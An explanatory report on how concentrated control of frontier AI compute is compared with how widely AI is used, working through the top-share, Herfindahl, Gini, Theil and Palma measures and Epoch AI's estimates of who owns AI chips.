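# Measuring how concentrated frontier AI is and how widely AI is used

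## What does it mean for AI to be widely used but narrowly controlled?

A few companies supply AI to a very large number of people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

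AI can be widely used but narrowly controlled because companies sell it as a service. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to a data centre, where chips run the model and send back an answer. The model stays in the data centre, and the user's phone does almost none of the work. Each chip serves many people in turn, so a company needs far fewer chips than it has users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year went to serving its users, around a billion people, which works out at about one H100 for every 1,150 users. They didn't need to own AI chips, and using ChatGPT gave them no say in how OpenAI used the rest of its computing.

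People want to measure this gap for several reasons. Some worry about competition. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech at the European Parliament, argues that a gatekeeper to computing power can determine whose models compete and whose startups grow. Governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers, a concern known in Europe as digital sovereignty. Others fear concentrated power itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, warns that concentrated access could give a few organisations disproportionate economic or political authority. But it also asks whether anyone could monitor powerful capabilities once they had spread widely, and concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. A fall in measured concentration is therefore not necessarily good news.

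### Chips, models and tokens

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which takes an enormous number of calculations. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training total of the models that Our World in Data charts, at about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10²⁶) calculations. A single H100 chip running non-stop at its peak rated speed, roughly two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, would take about 15,000 years to do that many.

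Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to produce an answer. The model reads and writes text in tokens, small units that are often pieces of words, and providers commonly charge by the token. A developer pays for training up front, while the cost of running the model grows with every question.

Compute means the computing capacity of the specialised chips that do both jobs. These chips differ a lot in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares rated speeds, but a chip's actual usefulness depends on the workload, so small differences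 in H100-equivalents probably don't mean much.

Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres, here the five companies named at the start. Frontier developers are the companies or divisions that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A person using ChatGPT therefore depends on OpenAI for the model, and OpenAI depends on other companies for most of its chips.

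Open-weight models make users less dependent on the developer, because anyone can download the parameters and the developer can't take back the copies. Users still need hardware to run them, which is a serious obstacle for large models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware costs for two leading open-weight models of early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight H100 chips, worth about $200,000, even after compression to a lower numerical precision. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight of the newer H200 chips, at $256,000 before the cost of servers.

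Renting was far cheaper for a single user. DeepSeek v3 cost $1.10 per million tokens of output through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to a model on someone else's machines). The money for the chips would have bought about 230 billion tokens, enough for someone using a million a day for more than 600 years. These prices are now out of date, but the reason for the gap still applies. A lone user would leave an eight-chip server idle nearly all the time, whereas a hosting company can fill it with other people's requests. So even when anyone may own a large model, it mostly makes sense to use it as a service. Small models are an exception, though, and Solaiman and colleagues point to a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer.

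### Access and control

Access means being able to use an AI system, possibly on someone else's terms. Control means being able to decide what a system or a stock of chips does, for whom and on what terms. In the words of *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of the promises made for AI, "Access is then leased to users, but the control remains with the owner."

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguished six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. The step from API to download matters most for control, because the user then gets a copy of the model for the first time. Before that step, the provider can change the model, raise the price or close the user's account.

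When OpenAI changed the endpoints for its GPT-3.5 models (the addresses programs use to reach them), hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings. The businesses behind these applications didn't lose access outright, but OpenAI determined when they would have to rewrite their software.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, uses the term private governance for cases where a company's contracts and technical decisions start to work like public rules. In his account, the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service matters to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those affected have no effective way to get them reviewed. Of these conditions, market shares bear mainly on how hard a provider is to replace, and only loosely. A hospital whose data, workflows and staff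 training are built around one supplier can't switch as quickly as someone who chats with a model for fun, however many rivals that supplier has. Rivals may also run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so, as Marciniak points out, a variety of products can depend on concentrated infrastructure.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

Technology companies often say they are democratising AI, usually when they make it cheaper or easier to use. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that the phrase covered four different aims.

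The most common aim of "democratizing AI" is wider use. Microsoft, for example, promised to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". Another aim is wider participation in development, which includes adapting existing models as well as building new ones. One example is BLOOM, a language model covering 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year. A third aim is to share the profits. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would commit in advance to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceeded a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1%. A fourth aim is to share governance, meaning influence over whether, how and by whom AI is built and used. Elections, regulation and citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot can provide some of this influence.

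These aims can conflict. For example, few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from directly using an AI tool for discovering drugs, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. If the public had a real say, it might well vote to restrict the tool to licensed researchers and make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them. Governance would then be more democratic and use less democratic, but the benefits would still be widely shared. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider use, development or profit-sharing is valuable only if it fits the interests of the people affected. They suggest the plainer phrase "broad accessibility" for mere availability.

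That seems right as a matter of language, but it leaves a practical difficulty, which the paper partly concedes. Existing democratic institutions cover only decisions inside democratic countries, and open consultations include only people who choose to take part.

Later work has supported the complaint about the word "democratisation". Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, examined 506 papers from leading conferences that used "democracy" or a related term as part of their argument. Of these, 213 discussed democratisation, and they overwhelmingly associated it with access, ease of use and lower costs. About 59% didn't explain how it would be achieved, and 75% didn't state its purpose. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) observes that equal access doesn't address differences in skills, knowledge and staff, so it doesn't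 guarantee that power will be redistributed.

Other researchers have tried to define the governance sense more precisely. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, proposed a scale of "Democracy Levels" that sets milestones for handing decisions to democratic processes. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, broke the process of building a system into separate decisions: whether to build it at all, which data to collect, how to label the data, what design to use, and what goals to train it towards. They write that a small number of people currently tend to make the consequential decisions. But the public could have a say in some decisions and not others, so its say in governance is hard to reduce to one number. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, looks at who holds the right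 to decide. The holder may be private owners, a state regulator, or a community that manages a shared resource under its own rules, and can differ for data, chips and models.

Some figures are available for use and revenue. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to research from MIT and Georgia Tech that Brookings cites. Open models account for the rest, so closed models earn about six times as much for the same amount of use. Any measure of how far closed models dominate therefore needs to specify whether it means use or revenue.

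### Three choices behind every measurement

Electricity illustrates the general problem because nearly everyone in a rich country uses it and very few people generate it. A country might have ten million homes, all connected to the grid, and four power companies that generate 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the supply. How concentrated electricity is there depends on whether we measure generation or use.

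How concentrated a resource is depends on what counts as holding it. For example, every home consumes some electricity, and the amounts probably differ only moderately between homes, but almost no home has any generating capacity.

The answer also depends on the reference group, the set of parties being compared. The largest of the four power companies has four times the generating capacity of the smallest, which is uneven but not extreme. Among ten million homes, the same capacity is distributed about as unequally as possible, because practically all of them have none. The results differ because only the second comparison includes parties with no capacity.

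The remaining choice is the formula that reduces the list of holdings to one number. About the simplest is the top share, which adds up the shares of the largest companies, but even this can rank countries differently depending on how many companies are counted. Suppose a neighbouring country also has four power companies, with shares of 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%. The neighbour is more concentrated if we count only the largest company (55% against 40%). The countries tie at 70% if we count the two largest, and the first country is more concentrated if we count the three largest (90% against 85%).

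A given degree of concentration could matter more in AI than in electricity, because AI models differ from one another and a provider can refuse certain requests or replace a model overnight. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever company generated it, and the supplier doesn't decide which appliances it will power.

The two figures at the start depend on the same choices. For OpenAI's 1.2 billion, the thing held is any use of the company's products in a given week, so someone who asked a single question counts the same as a programmer who ran AI agents all day. Out of a world population of about 8.3 billion, that is roughly one person in seven, if each user is a separate person. For the 71%, the thing held is chips owned, measured in H100-equivalents. The reference group is everyone who owns such chips, and the formula is the share held by the top five.

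How concentrated AI looks depends on what is measured. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings, but that figure covers all cloud computing, not just AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably had more compute available than any other developer at that point, but it hardly appears in the ownership figures because they count rented chips under the company that owns them.

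## What do top shares, the Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient tell us?

Top shares, the Herfindahl index and the Gini coefficient measure different things, and one can rise while another falls. To see why, suppose five companies own all 100 units of some kind of chip, with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%.

### Top shares

If p₁ is the largest share, p₂ the next largest and so on, we can write the top share of the k largest holders as:

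Top-k share = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

In the example, the largest company has 40%, the top two have 70% and the top three have 85%. These figures are easy to understand and require data on only a few holders. However, the result depends on the choice of k, as it did with the power companies. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure power, notes that top shares also show little about everyone outside the top group. They don't show how the leaders divide their share either, since 70% for the top two could mean 35% each, or 65% and 5%.

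Wealth statistics usually give the share held by a top percentage of people, such as the richest 1%, rather than by a fixed number of people. Abeltino and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Vitali and others, which found that 737 top shareholders, about 0.6% of all shareholders, controlled nearly 80% of the operating revenue of transnational corporations. That is a lot of shareholders to coordinate, which is easy to miss if the group is described only as the top 0.6%.

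### The Herfindahl index and the effective number

The Herfindahl index (HHI, for Herfindahl–Hirschman index) uses every holder's share. To calculate it, square each share and add up the results:

HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Here n is the number of holders. The example gives 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850 with shares in per cent, or 0.285 with shares as fractions. Both scales are common. A single holder of everything scores 10,000 with shares in per cent and 1 with shares as fractions.

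Squaring the shares gives large holders extra weight in the Herfindahl index. The two largest companies own 70% of the chips but contribute 2,500 of the index's 2,850 points, or about 88%. The smallest company owns 5% and contributes less than 1%.

The HHI is also a probability. If you pick a chip at random, put it back and pick again, the chance that both chips belong to the same company is 28.5%.

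An index value of 2,850 doesn't mean much to most people, so it helps to convert it into an effective number:

Effective number = 1 / HHI (with shares as fractions)

If five companies each held 20%, the HHI would be 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the effective number would be 5. The actual HHI is 0.285, which gives an effective number of 3.5, so by this index the five companies are as concentrated as 3.5 companies of equal size.

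The HHI rises when there are fewer holders and when their sizes differ more, as the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) explains. We can separate these two influences exactly. Let μ be the mean holding and σ the standard deviation. A company holding x units has a share of x/(nμ), so the HHI is the sum of all the x² divided by n²μ². The average of x² always equals μ² + σ², which makes the sum n(μ² + σ²). Dividing gives:

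HHI = (1 + CV²) / n

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example the mean is 20 and the variance is 170, so CV² is 170/400 = 0.425 and the HHI is (1 + 0.425)/5 = 0.285, or 2,850 points, as before. Five equal companies would score 2,000, so the other 850 points come from the differences between the companies' shares.

### When the small holders are reported as a lump

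Data on AI often list the largest holders individually and group the rest under "other". We can't calculate the HHI exactly from such data, but we can usually say how high or low it could be.

Suppose we know only that two companies hold 40% and 30%, and that smaller holders have the remaining 30%. These two companies contribute 2,500 points to the HHI. The remainder adds almost nothing if it is split among thousands of tiny holders, and 30² = 900 points if one company holds it all. The HHI is therefore between 2,500 and 3,400, and the effective number is between 2.9 and 4.0. If we also know that a third company holds 15%, the holders of only 15% are unknown, and the HHI is between 2,725 and 2,950.

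The upper limit on the HHI can be much lower than if we treated all the unnamed companies as one. Suppose the two largest companies have 25% and 15%, and the others have 60% combined. None of the others can have more than 15%, so they add the most to the HHI when there are four of them with 15% each. They then add 900 points, rather than the 3,600 that a single company with 60% would add. The HHI is therefore between 850 and 1,750. If we also know how many unnamed companies there are, we can raise the lower limit, because a combined share of R split among j companies adds at least R²/j.

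All of this assumes that "other" means other companies. Sometimes it means that the owner is unknown, which is a much bigger problem. If the 30% listed as "other" in the first case belonged to the company with 40%, the shares would be 70% and 30% and the HHI would be 5,800.

Knowing the top holders' shares helps much less in estimating the Gini coefficient. If two companies hold 40% and 30% and the remaining 30% is lumped together, the coefficient could be as low as 0.07 (if the lump is one company) or close to 1 (if it includes a huge number of companies with almost nothing).

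### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income and wealth. To calculate it, we line up the parties from the smallest holding to the largest. The Lorenz curve shows what share of the total is held by the bottom 10% of parties, the bottom 20%, and so on. In the example, the bottom 20% of companies (the smallest one) has 5% of the chips, the bottom 40% has 15%, the bottom 60% has 30%, and the bottom 80% has 60%.

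If everyone held the same amount, the bottom 20% would have 20%, the bottom 40% would have 40%, and the curve would be a straight diagonal line. Inequality makes it sag below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the two lines, or equivalently:

Gini = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

Joining the five points with straight lines gives an area of 0.32, so the Gini is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

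*Higher-order Gini indices* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2025) starts from another way to get the same answer. The Gini is the average difference between the holdings of two parties picked at random, where the same party can be picked twice, divided by twice the mean holding. In the example, the average difference is 14.4 units and the mean is 20, so the Gini is 14.4/40 = 0.36.

The lowest possible Gini coefficient is 0, when all holdings are equal. With n parties, the highest is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five companies and approaches 1 only in a large population.

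Two lists can have the same Gini even if the largest company's share is very different. Suppose one company has 56 units and four others have 11 each. The Gini is again 0.36, although the largest company now has more than half of the chips. The HHI, however, rises from 2,850 to 3,620.

This happens with real data too. Han and colleagues compared household wealth in several countries from 2000 to 2023. Since 2010, China's Gini has been similar to those of Canada and the United Kingdom, but the richest 1% and the richest 10% have consistently held larger shares in China. Han and colleagues therefore study a family of indices that use more than two random draws. The index of order m is the average gap between the largest and smallest of m randomly drawn holdings, divided by m times the mean. With m = 2 it is the ordinary Gini. Ten draws are much more likely than two to include a very rich household,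 and with m = 10 China's index is higher than those of Canada and the UK. On the two lists of five companies, which have identical Ginis, the tenth-order index is 0.17 for the original list and 0.20 for the one with the 56-unit leader.

### Parties that hold nothing

If we add 95 companies with no chips to the example, the HHI stays at 2,850, because the square of zero is zero, and the effective number stays at 3.5. But the Gini rises from 0.36 to 0.97.

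The Lorenz curve shows why. The first 95% of the line has nothing, so the curve stays at zero there and rises only over the last 5%. That last part is the old curve at the same height but a twentieth of the width, so the area under it is also a twentieth of what it was.

More generally, let f be the fraction of the population that holds anything and g the Gini among the holders alone. The area under the holders' own curve is (1 − g)/2. Squeezing the curve multiplies this by f. Putting the result into the formula for the Gini gives:

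G = 1 − f(1 − g)

In the example, f is 0.05 and g is 0.36, so G = 1 − 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.968.

When f is very small, g hardly affects the Gini. Among a million people of whom five own chips, the Gini is about 0.999997 if the five have the original unequal holdings and 0.999995 if they have equal ones. A Gini this close to 1 mostly reflects how few people own any chips, and we can't use it to judge whether one owner dominates the others. The Gini therefore depends heavily on the reference group, which matters a great deal when comparing companies with countries or individual people.

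A different change affects the HHI but not the Gini. Suppose five more companies appear, identical to the first five, so that two companies have 40 units, two have 30, and so on. Every share halves. Each squared share falls to a quarter of its old value, but there are twice as many of them, so the HHI halves to 1,425. The effective number of companies doubles to 7.0. The Gini is still 0.36, because the bottom 20% of companies still has 5% of the chips, the bottom 40% still has 15%, and the rest of the curve is unchanged.

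| | Companies | Top two | Top 20% of companies | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 5 | 70% | 40% | 2,850 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| 95 more with nothing | 100 | 70% | 100% | 2,850 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Original five duplicated | 10 | 40% | 40% | 1,425 | 7.0 | 0.36 |

The HHI and the effective number are the natural measures of how few holders have most of the total. The Gini measures how far the holdings are from an equal split across the whole population. The share held by a fixed number of holders is similar to the HHI, while the share held by a top percentage of holders behaves like the Gini.

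A merger can raise the HHI while lowering the Gini. If the two smallest of the original companies merge, the four remaining companies have 40, 30, 15 and 15 units. The HHI rises to 2,950 because fewer companies own the chips, but the Gini falls to 0.225 because those companies are closer in size. An analyst who used the Gini to look for monopoly would therefore wrongly conclude that the merger had reduced concentration.

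The Gini and the HHI can be far apart, as they are for Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for supplying AI models and for rating other people's. It is divided into marketplaces called subnets, where participants who stake more tokens have more influence over the ratings. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined the stakes of about 121,600 wallets in 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. The average Gini was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The average HHI was only 0.14, and the median was 0.09, which is what about 11 equal wallets would produce. So stakes were extremely unequal, but most subnets didn't have a single dominant wallet.

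Subnets with more wallets also tended to have a lower HHI (correlation −0.67). We would expect this because the formula has n in the denominator, unless inequality grew along with the number of wallets. Lui and Sun found that in more than half of the subnets, under 1% of the wallets held a 51% majority of the stake, and they warn that such small coalitions could take control. The number of wallets matters more for this risk than the percentage, because 1% of a subnet with 10,000 wallets is still 100 wallets. But one person can own many wallets, so fewer people might need to cooperate.

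### The Theil and Palma measures

The Theil index is useful when the population divides into groups, such as countries. It weights each party's share by the logarithm of how far that share is above or below an equal split:

Theil = Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ)

The sum runs over all parties, ln is the natural logarithm, and a party with nothing contributes zero. The original five companies have a Theil index of 0.217, on a scale from 0 to ln 5 (about 1.61).

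Unlike the Gini, the Theil index always splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. If group j has a share sⱼ of the chips and a share wⱼ of the companies, and its own Theil index is Tⱼ, then:

Theil = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / wⱼ) + Σ sⱼ Tⱼ

Suppose the two largest companies are in one country and the other three are in another. The first country has 70% of the chips and 40% of the companies. The between-country part is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.184, and the within-country part is 0.033. About 85% of the inequality is therefore between the countries, so equalising holdings inside each country would remove only the other 15%.

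The Palma ratio is the share of the top 10% divided by the share of the bottom 40%. It is easy to explain and works well for incomes, because nearly everyone has some income. It usually doesn't work for AI chips. If the example includes the 95 companies with no chips, the bottom 40% has a share of zero and the ratio is undefined.

### The merger threshold

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl index is above 1,800. People sometimes use this threshold to judge whether part of the AI industry is too concentrated, but it was meant for the narrower purpose of deciding which mergers to scrutinize.

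In *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the HHI to decide which mergers to presume harmful. They presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption with other evidence. An HHI of 2,850 does not by itself break any rule.

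When two companies with shares a and b merge, their contribution to the HHI rises from a² + b² to (a + b)², an increase of 2ab. If the companies with 10% and 5% combine, the HHI goes up by 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 points. The presumption requires an increase of more than 100 points, so it does not apply to this merger. It would apply to a merger between the companies with 15% and 10%, which would add 300 points.

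An HHI of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal companies (five would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667). The choice of 1,800 as a threshold has no mathematical basis. The agencies first used it in 1982. In 2010 they raised the threshold for presuming harm to 2,500, or four equal companies, and required the merger to raise the HHI by more than 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The 2023 guidelines returned to 1,800 because the agencies thought the original threshold better reflected the law and the risks to competition. Under a new chairman, the FTC has since confirmed that those guidelines remain in effect. A market with an HHI of 2,200 would therefore have been above the threshold in 2005, below it in 2015 and above it again today.

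The 1,800 threshold is also designed for a market, in which customers could switch between the products on offer, and the shares are normally shares of sales. Chip ownership is somewhat different, since companies keep many of their chips for their own use. An HHI for chip ownership still shows how few owners there are, but whether it is above 1,800 has no legal significance, and I wouldn't read much into a figure slightly above or below that.

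### Concentration in the AI supply network

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to apply these measures across the AI industry, shows how easily they can mislead. It introduces a public dataset of relationships between organisations, such as who supplies, funds or works with whom.

The team started with 36 providers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For each one, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of partnerships, deals and investments. A language model then extracted every pair of organisations with a relationship from the pages and classified the relationship. The data up to October 2026 come from more than 13,000 documents and cover about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the team removed those that appeared fewer than three times. In a manual check of 50 randomly chosen relationships,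 45 were right in every field checked, four could not be checked because their sources were no longer available, and one had the wrong status.

The concentration measures use only established relationships between companies. A company's "share" is its fraction of all relationships in the data. The table shows results for the whole network and for five parts of it.

| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
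|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Compute and hardware is the most concentrated part by every measure. Its Gini coefficient of 0.881 is very high, and the top 10% of companies have more than 85% of the relationships. But that top 10% is 74 of 740 companies. The effective number of 18.4 also suggests a fairly large group, and the HHI is only 540 on the 10,000-point scale. Relationships involving compute are very unequally distributed, but they are not confined to three or four companies.

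The order of the parts can also depend on the measure. Data has the lowest Gini in the table, which makes it the most equal part by that measure. But its effective number is slightly lower than that of the supply of goods and services, which has a much higher Gini. The supply network has about three times as many companies, and most of the extra ones have very few relationships, so they raise the Gini but barely change the effective number.

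All these figures count reported relationships, not money or chips. A multibillion-dollar chip order and a small software partnership each count once in a given month. Repeated reports within a month don't add to the count, so the April 2026 partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI counts once even though 35 documents mention it. A relationship counts again if it is reported in a later month. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months of the data, which probably reflects press coverage as much as new investment. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

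The search method also affects the results. A program that looks for news about 36 companies will find many relationships involving those 36, and the authors warn that this skews their rankings. The data also omit small companies whose deals the English-language press didn't cover. Under the rule for parties that hold nothing, adding another 740 companies with no reported compute relationships would raise the Gini for compute from 0.881 to 0.94 but would not change the HHI.

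Cen and colleagues also tracked the whole network in three-month periods from December 2022 to June 2026. The number of companies rose steadily. The Gini and the top 10% share fell during the first year, but they and the effective number trended roughly upwards over the full period. They conclude that concentration is growing and suggest that activity among the largest companies is increasing faster than the fringe of small companies is expanding.

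A higher effective number, as the paper defines it, means less concentration. The Gini and the effective number indicate opposite changes in concentration here, so the data don't show a simple rise.

The arrival of many small companies can produce this pattern. Suppose 20 newcomers with one unit each join the original five companies, whose holdings stay the same. The total is now 120 units. The effective number rises from 3.5 to 5.0 because the newcomers reduce everyone else's share. The Gini also rises, from 0.36 to 0.69, because most companies now have very little. The top 20% of companies used to be one company with 40% of the chips, and is now five companies with 83%.

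The claim that the leaders have pulled ahead could still be right, because the same three measures can rise without any newcomers. Suppose five companies go from 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 units to 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5. The effective number rises from 2.5 to 3.0 because the leader has lost share to a strong second company. The Gini rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. The share of the top 20%, which here is just the largest company, falls from 60% to 40%, but the share of the top 40% rises from 70% to 80%. With more companies in the list, the top 10% could easily include both leaders, and its share could rise too.

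The combined share of a fixed number of companies would help to tell these explanations apart. The top two companies' share falls from 70% to 58% in the case with 20 newcomers, but rises from 70% to 80% in the case where a second leader emerges. A similar check on the real network would track the combined share of, say, the ten most connected companies in each period.

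## Who owns the world's AI chips, and how is that estimated?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because those data weren't final. As of September 2026, its key findings included no figure for this share later than the end of 2025.

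Google is comfortably the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total at roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports approximate holdings for the other four hyperscalers from the same dataset. The article contradicts Epoch AI about which chips Amazon uses, but its figures for the five companies add up to 71% of 20 million, which is consistent with the headline figure.

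| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Chinese companies, combined | just over 1 | just over 5% | |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | about 16% | |

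xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. "Everyone else" is mostly neoclouds, which are newer and smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. There are at least dozens of them, and CoreWeave is by far the largest. The rest includes research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. The table lists rented chips under their owners.

### From chip sales to chip owners

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI starts with sales and works out who bought the chips. For each of five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), it estimates how many chips of each type shipped each quarter, using reported revenue, average prices, company statements and analysts' research. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which reports its revenue from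 computing chips and has disclosed some shipment totals. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, because known data centres give a solid minimum but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence.

Some designers' chips are easy to assign to owners. Through 2025, Google kept all its TPUs and Amazon kept all its Trainium chips, though they rented some of them out. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign, and they matter most because they make up about two-thirds of the total.

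Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer bought, but it tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. This share is usually about 50%, but the group of customers it covers changes. For the quarter ending in July 2025, the 50% covered "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, "slightly over 50%" covered the top five customers, including Meta. Meta accounts for more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so the five companies' combined share fell between those quarters, from around 60% to perhaps 53%.

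Analysts' estimates help to divide this revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, counted chips instead, estimating that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as any other American hyperscaler. Epoch AI averages the two sources and adjusts for the roughly 12% of Nvidia's revenue that comes from other products, such as gaming chips.

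These estimates mostly describe 2024, yet Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. To update them, Epoch AI looked at capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure than the year before. That seems wrong for a company rapidly expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13%. It estimated about 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle.

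The largest buyers get discounts, so their share of chips is somewhat higher than their share of revenue. Suppose hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else. The average price is then 95% of the full price, and a hyperscaler paying 90% has a share of chips 95/90, or about 1.06, times its share of revenue. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03. Epoch AI increases the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

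Finally, it converts the chips into H100-equivalents and runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing different plausible values for sales and customer shares each time. The published figure is the median result, and the error range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's TPUs, that range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI points out that the estimated ranges for two companies' chip holdings can overlap even when it is fairly certain which owns more. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than the median estimate, Microsoft and Meta both probably own fewer than estimated, but Microsoft still owns more than Meta.

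### How far to trust the estimate

Epoch AI divided Nvidia's 2025 sales among buyers largely by judgement. It chose shares that fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending, but other combinations would fit too. It gives Amazon and Google equal shares mainly because it lacks the evidence to separate them. For Oracle, it had only one analyst's estimate, which was for 2024. The AMD figures also rely heavily on a single firm, Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of all units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024. Epoch AI puts Meta's 2025 share at 30% to 60%. AMD is small enough that this uncertainty hardly affects the world total.

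CoreWeave is the best-documented owner, and its revenue can be used to check the estimate of its chips. It disclosed that it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 and 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. From these figures and each chip type's power needs, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000. At typical rental prices, the chips it had running would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with its reported revenue of $5.1 billion. Microsoft and Google can't be checked this way because they don't report their income from AI chips separately.

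Counting chips at known sites would be a more direct test. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest can still be estimated only from sales.

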